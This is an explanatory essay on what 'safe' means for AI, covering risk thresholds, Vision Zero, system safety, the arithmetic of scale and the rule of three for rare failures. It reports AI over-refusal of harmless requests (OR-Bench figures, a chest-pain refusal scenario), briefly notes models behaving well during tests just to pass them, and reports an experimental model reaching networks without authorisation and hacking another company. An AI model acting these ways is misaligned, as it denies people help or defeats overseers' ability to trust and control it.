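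Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and each skier has an 8 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits shooting each skier when the two shootings are considered separately, because each carries an 8 percent risk of killing an innocent person. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is only 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85 percent. Shooting both therefore carries about a 15 percent risk of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule forbids it.

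Two acts that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together. Huemer imagines a bomb that is defused if you cut either the red or the blue wire but explodes if you cut both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other. But shooting one skier does not make the other more likely to be innocent, so it is hard to see why it would make shooting the other wrong.

One reply is to judge each shot separately and ignore the combined risk. Jackson and Smith anticipated this and asked what you should do if one bullet could hit both skiers. Firing it is a single act with a 15 percent risk, so the rule would let you kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one. Tarsney answers that firing the one bullet still involves two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. But if you can only shoot both or neither, he has to say the shot is wrong. Whether you may kill both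 then depends on whether you could have spared one, which he admits is very counterintuitive.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch gave a different reply in 2008, suggesting that the threshold should apply to each possible victim because constraints against killing protect individuals. Each skier's risk of being wrongly killed is 8 percent, below the 10 percent threshold, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. This removes the paradox in the original case and fits the idea that each person can object to what you do to him. But the paradox returns if two separate acts each threaten the same person.

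Huemer mainly objects that a limit on each person's risk ignores how many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more people than it would kill. The threshold is again 10 percent.

| Tactic | Risk to each possible innocent victim | Innocent people killed, on average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1 percent | 0.1 | Forbidden |
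| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all combatants or all innocent | 10 percent | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people | 10 percent | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

If the soldier can use only the first tactic or the third, the rule requires him to destroy a city. A safety rule for AI that limited only the risk to each user would have the same flaw. A company could meet it by spreading a danger over a huge number of people so that each faced only a small risk, even if some of them were certain to die.

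Limiting the total risk instead leads back towards paralysis. Suppose the chance of imprisoning at least one innocent person must stay below 10 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most one in ten thousand. After about 1,050 convictions at that level, the total risk would pass 10 percent and the courts would have to stop. A limit on the total risk has the same effect on any system that people use very many times.

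### Which absolute rules survive

Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may know that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he can't be sure that he won't. Huemer replies that limiting the rule to intentional harm doesn't remove the uncertainty, because someone can intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The rule would also do little for AI safety. If a company's chatbot gives a lethal dose by mistake and a patient dies, the company hasn't broken the rule, because it intended no harm.

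The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version, which keeps the absolute rule for harm that is certain but lets people weigh risks. Suppose that saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, and that killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000 points. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but a risk of up to 10 percent can be justified if it would save enough lives. This avoids paralysis, and the 10 percent threshold follows from the values, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

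The drawback is that additional lives must eventually count for very little. In the skiers case, suppose that saving ten people is worth 90 points and saving twenty is worth 99. An 8 percent risk of killing an innocent person subtracts 80 points, so you may shoot one skier. Shooting the other would then gain only 9 points and lose another 80, so you should let the second group die. The theory escapes the paradox because it no longer implies that each shot is permissible whatever you do about the other. But the second group could reasonably object that their lives are counted as worth a tenth as much as the first group's.

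Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends strict priorities differently, by letting people ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith points out that whether a risk is small can depend on how one describes it. Suppose you may ignore any risk below one in five million, and you give a friend a pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance that the pill is poisoned is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if you count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and you could ignore them all. A chatbot developer could do the same by dividing the risk that the chatbot gives a lethal dose into a separate risk for each medicine.

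Smith proposes that we ignore a possible outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver with a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, we expect to find a cause, such as a sudden faint. If you pick a pill at random from the pile and it is poisoned, no special explanation is needed, so you cannot ignore that risk. By this standard, a developer arguably could not ignore rare errors that its model makes in the ordinary course of producing answers. But Smith's test is harder to apply than a numerical threshold, because people can disagree about what needs a special explanation.

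Huemer would give up absolutism. He thinks that a person's rights can have great but not infinite weight, and that a 1 percent chance of violating them should count for a hundredth as much as a certain violation. Both this view and the version with capped values let people act in a risky world. A rule that forbids every risk can't be defended, and a threshold can be defended only by accepting some strange conclusions.

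These arguments are weaker against a fixed limit that a regulator adopts as policy. A regulator can set a limit of 10 percent, much like a speed limit, without claiming that it marks a deep moral boundary. But the regulator has to say what the limit applies to, because a limit per answer, a limit per person and a limit on total deaths permit different things.

### When refusing causes harm

Suppose a company makes its assistant refuse every medical question, so that it can never give dangerous medical advice. A woman asks whether chest pain that has spread to her jaw can wait until morning. The assistant replies that it can't discuss health, and she goes to bed, when a correct answer would have sent her to hospital.

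A company whose assistant refuses all medical questions can truthfully report that it gave no harmful medical answers. Whether the assistant caused no harm depends on whether harm from refusals counts. If it doesn't, any assistant can meet the standard by refusing every question. If it does, the company has no option without risk, because some answers will be wrong and some refusals will leave people without help they needed. The company could reduce the harm by having the assistant tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but that is already medical advice.

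A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. Justin Cui and colleagues measured this with OR-Bench, a test they presented in 2025. They used a language model to write requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and other models to filter out any that were actually harmful. The resulting 80,000 requests cover ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm, and include a subset of about 1,000 that even strong models tended to refuse. They also added 600 harmful requests to identify models that avoided over-refusal by answering everything.

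Cui and colleagues tested 32 models. On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused roughly nine in ten harmless requests, and GPT-4 Turbo refused roughly one in eight. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The test counted refusals and did not measure whether they harmed anyone.

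The correlation doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A model that gets better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But a developer who demands zero harmful answers from an imperfect model will push it towards refusing whenever it is uncertain, and many of the people it refuses will have good reasons for asking.

### Zero as a goal

The best defence of zero risk treats it as a goal. In 1997 Sweden adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term aim is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007, *Vision Zero*). The Swedish transport administration, Trafikverket, presents this as an ethical position in *This is Vision Zero*. It argues that roads should be no different from workplaces, trains, ships and planes, where people already take it for granted that nobody should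 die in accidents.

The policy aims to prevent deaths rather than all accidents. Drivers will keep making mistakes, so engineers try to design roads on which those mistakes don't kill. For example, they replace a crossroads with a roundabout, where cars may still collide, but at lower speeds and less directly.

Critics called the goal irrational, mainly because Sweden could not reach it. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) explains that this kind of criticism assumes an unattainable goal is no use for choosing what to do. She cautiously defends such goals. In earlier work, she and Hansson had argued that a goal is rational if adopting it helps to achieve it. The goal should be precise and should motivate the people who have to act on it. It should also be possible to get closer to the goal and to measure that progress.

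A goal of zero deaths can guide people even if no one ever reaches it. The goal is precise, officials can count deaths, and a country can have fewer of them each year. It may also motivate people better than a target of 200 deaths, which could suggest that the 200th death is acceptable. Belin argues in a thesis on Vision Zero that even unrealistic targets can inspire people to do more than they otherwise would.

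Some evidence suggests that ambitious targets help. Rune Elvik compared Norwegian counties in the 1980s and found that those with highly ambitious numerical targets for road safety reduced accidents per kilometre driven the most. But the counties that set such targets may already have cared more about safety, so the targets may not account for all of the improvement.

Sweden's own record is mixed. It set an interim target of at most 270 road deaths in 2007, and 471 people died. Trafikverket's *Management by objectives* reports that an evaluation found the main reason was too few effective measures. The government had also set the target without consulting the organisations that would have to meet it. But deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 229 in 2023. Safer cars and better medical care contributed, so these totals don't show how much of the decline was due to the goal.

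Sweden was able to adopt Vision Zero in 1997 without closing its roads because it made zero deaths a goal, not a condition for permission to drive. Under that goal, a road with two deaths a year is better than one with five, and officials should keep looking for a road with none. A condition would instead have divided roads into those people may use and those they may not, and because every road carries some risk of death, Sweden would have had to close them all.

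Someone who demands zero harm from AI could mean it as a goal or as a condition for using the system. A health service whose goal is zero lethal answers can run its chatbot today but must keep improving it. If zero is a condition, the service must keep the chatbot switched off until somebody shows that it cannot give a lethal answer. The goal alone protects nobody from a bad chatbot, since a service with a terrible record can sincerely say it is aiming for zero. A regulator can combine the two by setting a fixed limit that the chatbot must meet before release and requiring further improvement afterwards. The regulator would also have to count the people harmed by refusals, because otherwise the easiest way to approach zero is to stop answering.

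## What "safe" means in different uses

A limit on harm means little until someone specifies what the system will be used for. The same language model could suggest kitten names in one app and morphine doses in another. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the first app occasionally suggests a silly name, while the second may kill someone. Whether the model is safe therefore depends on the app.

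### Why safety belongs to a system in use

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choices about the model alone cannot make AI safe. He builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered the study of safety in software-controlled systems. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the software, machinery, people and organisations around them interact.

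Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. If a hospital program warns about every dangerous combination of drugs but also about hundreds of trivial ones, tired nurses will click past all the warnings, and patients will come to harm even though the program never failed. A robot whose camera often fails to spot people can still be safe if opening the gate to its cage cuts the power.

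Dobbe's main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust its predictions until they pass a fairness test. But if the police patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records may become training data for the next version. Changing the model alone cannot break this loop.

He also uses Leveson's work to list what anyone needs to control a process safely: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate picture of the process. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of software that rated each family's risk. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes, and some people killed themselves. In Dobbe's analysis, the software influenced decisions even though it relied on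 illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. With a more accurate program, officials would have accused fewer innocent families, but those they did accuse would still have needed a fair way to contest the decision.

A developer can use this wide view of safety to blame everyone else. To prevent this, Dobbe draws the boundary of the system around the conditions its designers can influence, and assigns responsibility for the rest to named organisations. A model that makes fewer mistakes will still make most systems that contain it safer, so tests of a model are evidence about a system's safety, even though they can't settle whether the system is safe.

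### Operational design domains

Engineers use an operational design domain to state the conditions in which a system is meant to work and is claimed to be safe. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf extends it to AI in general. Her version records the area of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, the characteristics (such as age or disability) that make some people more vulnerable, and the assets at stake.

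For example, a health service might state that its medicines chatbot answers typed questions from adults about two hundred drugs. If the service later lets people upload photographs of pill bottles, the chatbot could misread a blurred label. The old safety evidence doesn't cover this new kind of failure.

A strict safety requirement is easier to meet in a narrow domain, so a developer may be tempted to narrow the domain on paper until the safety claim is true, even though people still use the product outside it. The ISO/IEC guide on safety tries to prevent this by telling standards writers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the supplier did not intend but could easily have predicted. For example, a parent might ask an adults-only chatbot about a baby's fever.

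A stated domain therefore protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. Dobbe notes that after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, American investigators criticised the design of the car's automation for letting the driver use it in ways the manufacturer had warned against. Similarly, the medicines chatbot would need to detect that a question is about a baby and refer the parent to a pharmacist.

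### Models without a fixed use

General-purpose models have no operational design domain unless someone defines one. Khlaaf thinks this makes their safety intractable to evaluate, because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. She proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use.

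Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion about misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Suppose a model is asked to write an email reminding staff to update their passwords. An office manager could send that email, but so could a thief who adds a link to a fake login page. The text may be identical in both cases, and the model has no information about how it will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for example in the filters that check incoming email.

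Separate assessments become harder when engineers build a general-purpose model into a specialised system, which Coldicutt and colleagues expect to happen more often. They say AI in engineered systems faces much more scrutiny than consumer AI, but question whether anyone can give reliable assurance about general-purpose models in critical infrastructure. Such models can invent facts, their results can be hard to reproduce, and some can behave well during a test just to pass it.

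Many researchers reply that some dangers don't depend much on the intended use. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, that matters whether the developer sells it as a tutor or a customer service assistant. In 2023 Toby Shevlane, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues proposed that developers test for such dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks and manipulation, before they release a model or even finish training it. The major AI companies have since adopted such tests.

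This reply is right about a limited set of severe harms and is compatible with the rest of Khlaaf's argument. A capability test can reveal a hazard, but the risk also depends on who gets access, what safeguards are in place, and what else an attacker would need. A model too dangerous to offer to the public might be acceptable in a locked laboratory that develops vaccines. A model could also give terrible advice to a suicidal teenager even if it passes every test for dangerous capabilities.

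Testing is also a use, and it can cause harm. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, over several days. OpenAI had not released the model but had already put it into a system with tools and a way to reach other people's computers. That system needed an operational design domain, and a way to enforce it, before any product existed.

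### Five uses compared

The table compares five uses of AI. Its last column gives the unit of exposure, which is the denominator in the rate of harm.

| Use | Boundary of use | Dominant harms | People exposed | Can the harm be undone? | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic medical software | Stated disease, patients and equipment | Missed disease, needless treatment | Patients | False alarms often; missed disease often not | Scan or test |
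| Consumer chatbot also used by minors | Almost none | Self-harm, delusions, bad medical advice | Users and the people around them | Distress sometimes; death never | Conversation |
| Hiring screen | One employer's applicants for stated jobs | Discrimination, lost income | Applicants, who rarely chose it | Partly, if someone notices | Application |
| Control of industrial machinery | A physical site and stated operating conditions | Crushed limbs, burns, explosions, spills | Workers and neighbours | Damage to equipment usually; serious injuries rarely | Hour of operation, or demand on a safety function |
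| Software agent with access to live systems | Whatever its accounts and connections can reach | Deleted or stolen data, outages | The owner, its customers and strangers | Deletions if there are backups; leaks never | Action or task |

**Diagnostic medical software** has the clearest legal test of the five. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness for the highest-risk devices. Under FDA regulations, a device meets the safety requirement when its probable benefits to health "outweigh any probable risks" for its intended uses and conditions of use, and the evidence shows "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". This is the engineering sense of "safe", applied to specified uses. Most AI devices reach the American market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one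 already on sale.

The FDA has good reason to tie safety to a use. Suppose diagnostic software detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. A hospital runs it on 10,000 patients with symptoms, of whom 1,000 have the disease. It misses 100 of them, and two thirds of its alarms are correct (900 out of 1,350). A screening programme runs the same software on 10,000 people without symptoms, of whom 50 have the disease. It misses 5 of them, but only about one alarm in twelve is correct (45 out of roughly 540). The hospital should worry mainly about missed cases, while the screening programme should worry about sending healthy people for biopsies.

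**A consumer chatbot** has almost no boundary, since anyone can ask it anything. A company can set a minimum age, but children borrow phones and lie about their age. OpenAI has tried to enforce a boundary with software. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), the company said it had built a system to predict users' ages and released tools for parents. The United States has no general standard for how safe a chatbot must be, but it has some narrower rules. For example, a 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Otherwise, states rely mostly on general consumer protection law, which mainly governs what companies tell their customers.

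**A hiring screen** may never injure anyone, and its main harm is moral. American civil rights law doesn't require equal pass rates across sexes or races, but if a screen rejects one group disproportionately, the employer must show that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) noted that Europe's draft AI Act treated software that ranks CVs as high-risk.

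It matters whether risk is counted per application or per applicant, because the same software may screen one applicant many times. Suppose a screen wrongly rejects 10 percent of good candidates. If twenty employers used unrelated screens, each with this error rate, a good candidate who applied to all of them would almost certainly get past most. If they all used the same screen and it judged her the same way each time, she would have a 10 percent chance of being rejected everywhere. The error rate per application is the same in both cases, but only the shared screen poses a real risk of shutting someone out of a whole profession.

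**Control of industrial machinery** has the most detailed engineering standard, IEC 61508. It sorts safety functions into four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), and higher levels require a lower chance of dangerous failure. At level 2, a function that acts only in emergencies, such as a shut-down valve, may fail in at most one emergency in a hundred. A level 2 function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

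According to Sovrano and Masetti, the standard does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, because AI can make software less predictable, harder to understand and test, and harder to check against its specification. Standards for machinery and railways are similar. Sovrano and Masetti think this has kept useful AI out of industry, such as programs that would save energy by deciding when to heat railway points in winter.

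This reading of the standard is somewhat broad. The relevant entry in the 2010 edition concerns "artificial intelligence – fault correction", a way for software to repair its own errors, and does not specifically address modern neural networks. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it to an assessor. Engineers can let AI adjust a glass furnace for efficiency while a simple conventional switch cuts off the fuel above a set temperature. If the AI makes a bad decision, the factory loses a batch of glass, but the switch still protects the workers.

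**A software agent** can take actions in live systems, such as editing a company's customer database or paying its bills. Its permissions and any security flaws it can exploit determine what it can reach, which may go far beyond the task its owner had in mind. People and organisations that don't use the agent can therefore be exposed to harm, as Hugging Face was. No widely adopted standard sets a limit on how often an agent may take a harmful action. American law forbids people to intentionally access computers without authorisation, but this rule is hard to apply when an agent breaks in and no person intended it to.

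Whether harm can be undone should affect how much risk we allow. A firm might accept an agent that deletes the wrong file once in a thousand tasks, provided it can restore the file from a backup within minutes. It shouldn't accept an agent that publishes patients' records at the same rate, because nobody can make the readers forget them. A developer can sometimes make harm reversible without improving the model, for instance by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes so that a person can cancel it.

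### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm once in a million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it every day. It then causes a thousand serious harms a day. If it has 500 million users, each has two conversations a day on average. The same rate can be stated per conversation, per day or per user.

| How the rate is stated | Result |
|---|---|
| Per conversation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
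| Per average user, per year (730 conversations) | About 1 in 1,370 |
| Per average user, over ten years | About 1 in 137 |
| All users, per day | 1,000 harms |
| All users, per year | 365,000 harms |

The company could truthfully advertise that 99.9999 percent of its conversations cause no serious harm, even though, at a billion conversations a day, there would be a thousand victims daily. To get below one serious harm a year at that volume, it would need a rate of less than one in 365 billion conversations.

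Averages also hide differences between users. A lonely teenager who starts twenty conversations a day has ten times the average exposure. Some users are also more vulnerable in each conversation. If all the harm fell on 1 percent of users, perhaps people already close to a breakdown, each would have about a 7 percent chance of serious harm every year. The other 99 percent would face no risk and might not understand why anyone criticizes the chatbot.

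The same one-in-a-million figure can be excellent or alarming in other uses. A machine that fails dangerously once in a million hours would run continuously for about 114 years, on average, before such a failure. Ten thousand of these machines running continuously would have about 88 such failures a year in total. An agent that takes one harmful action in a million, and needs 500 actions for each task, causes harm in about one task in 2,000.

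A fixed limit can therefore become too lax as a service grows, even if the system itself doesn't change. The health service's limit of one lethal answer in ten million might look strict for a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day, since it allows one such answer every 2.7 years on average. At a billion questions a day, the same limit would allow an average of 100 lethal answers a day.

None of these figures is enough to decide whether the chatbot should stay on, because the number of people it helps also grows with the number of conversations. People need different figures for different decisions. A parent deciding whether to let her son use the chatbot should ask about the risk to someone like him over a year, while a health minister needs the total. An engineer comparing two versions can use the rate per conversation. A regulator who sets a limit should state the unit and the number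 of uses it assumes, and should review the limit when that number rises.

### What people hear when a company calls a product safe

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also mention bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and agents that commit computer crimes. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

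Calling a product "safe" without specifying the use, the harm or the evidence leaves most of the claim for the listener to fill in. The states suing OpenAI focus on use by children. They object, for example, to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, which a parent could take as a promise that the app is suitable for a child of that age. They cite a wide range of harms, from self-harm to hacking. They also challenge the evidence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

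The states say less about the rate, but some of their public remarks suggest that they would accept only zero. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports two such remarks from the announcement at the Iowa Capitol. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that society should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and answered, "we refuse to accept that." West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, praised what AI might do for medicine and energy but said "it can't hurt our children."

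Altman defended the idea of acceptable risk, but he rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control over AI, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. The weak point in his position is who accepts the risk. An adult who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes can reasonably choose to use it anyway. A 13-year-old in distress is in a much worse position to make that choice, and so is a parent who has heard only that the product is safe.

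OpenAI's reply also uses the engineering sense of "safe". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. The company added, "While no system can be perfect, we'll continue to work with experts", and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. On rogue agents, Fortune reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

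The reply is true, since no chatbot is perfect, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. To win, the states need to show that the company led people to expect more safety than it delivered, not that ChatGPT had to be perfectly safe. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, judges a claim by how reasonable people in its audience would understand it, and many state laws take a similar approach. Parents are unlikely to know the engineering definition, so relying on it may not help OpenAI much. OpenAI has a better defence if it never promised anything specific, because courts often dismiss vague praise as sales talk. It could also show that it told users plainly about the risks.

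The date of each claim also matters, because the system keeps changing. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before that. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

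The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing until the company adds safeguards, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026). Other states have brought similar cases. California accused the company of deceptive safety claims in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, asked a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the court agreed, OpenAI could still make narrower claims that its evidence supported, such as how often the current version gave dangerous answers when testers posed as suicidal 15-year-olds, and how many conversations they tried.

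## What testing can show about rare failures

A company that reports no dangerous answers in its tests should also report how many tests it ran. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty has a 13 percent chance of giving none in a hundred tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers put n questions to the health service's medicines chatbot, and it never gives a lethal dose. Let p be its true rate of lethal answers. If every question carries the same risk and the result of one test tells us nothing about the next, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any rate so high that it would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

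> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians use 3/n as the upper bound on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence, and call this the rule of three.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can say with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate is below one in a hundred.

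If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use it a billion times a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests don't show this. To show that the medicines chatbot meets its limit of one lethal answer in ten million, testers would need 30 million answers with no lethal ones. If they found one lethal answer, they would need about 47 million answers in total, with no other lethal ones.

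The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent only raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n. No number of tests can provide complete certainty, because a chatbot with a tiny failure rate always has some chance of passing them all.

### A billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the combined working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that the planes of a modern type may make up to a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes, so the requirement comes to roughly one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years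 would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each plane has several systems that could cause one.

Engineers would need three billion failure-free hours of testing to show that a system meets this target, by the rule of three. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running at once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculate an even longer time because they use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that target, testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examine the usual methods for reducing the amount of testing needed.

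Engineers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

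Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and use the answer that most versions give. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. A developer who has a second language model check the first one's answers faces the same problem, because both models may well get the same questions wrong.

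Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testers would need about 16 months on average to see a failure at the target rate. Chatbots have a similar advantage, since a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. A developer could therefore generate 30 million test answers, but that is too many for a team of pharmacists to check. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short article looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is now whether the simulation and the marking are right. A program could mark the answers, but if it never recognises a certain kind of lethal answer, testers won't learn whether the chatbot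 gives answers of that kind.

### How far a driverless car must drive

The best-known calculation of this sort for AI is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

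This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars kill people, testers have to estimate a fatality rate or compare two rates, and both take much longer.

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
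| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that cars which are 20 percent safer really are safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes that testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, testers would need 215 billion miles to detect the difference in deaths. Testing takes longer when the cars' safety is closer to that of human drivers.

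Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish a death rate by test driving alone before they sell the cars. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million. Driverless fleets have gone much further since, so people can now check some safety claims against the fleets' actual records.

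The figure of 275 million miles also depends on every mile carrying the same risk, which means that the software, roads and traffic stay the same throughout. In practice, a developer would update the software many times in 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They acknowledge that allowing for this would increase the mileage.

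### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Regulators certify commercial aircraft, and very few crash. They rely both on testing and on engineers' examination of how each system is designed and built. The rule of three uses only the test results. It gives the same upper bound on the failure rate for a simple valve controller that experts have studied for years as for a program nobody has examined, if both have passed the same number of tests without failing.

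Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include what she already believes. She starts with a prior, which is how probable she thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates these probabilities using the test results. She can then state how probable it is that the failure rate is below a given bound, which is what most people want to know. Under the rule of three, she can state only that a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were above the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference between these two kinds of confidence.

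A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor knows that much. If she picks a convenient curve, she adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial statement of her beliefs, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below one in a hundred million." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

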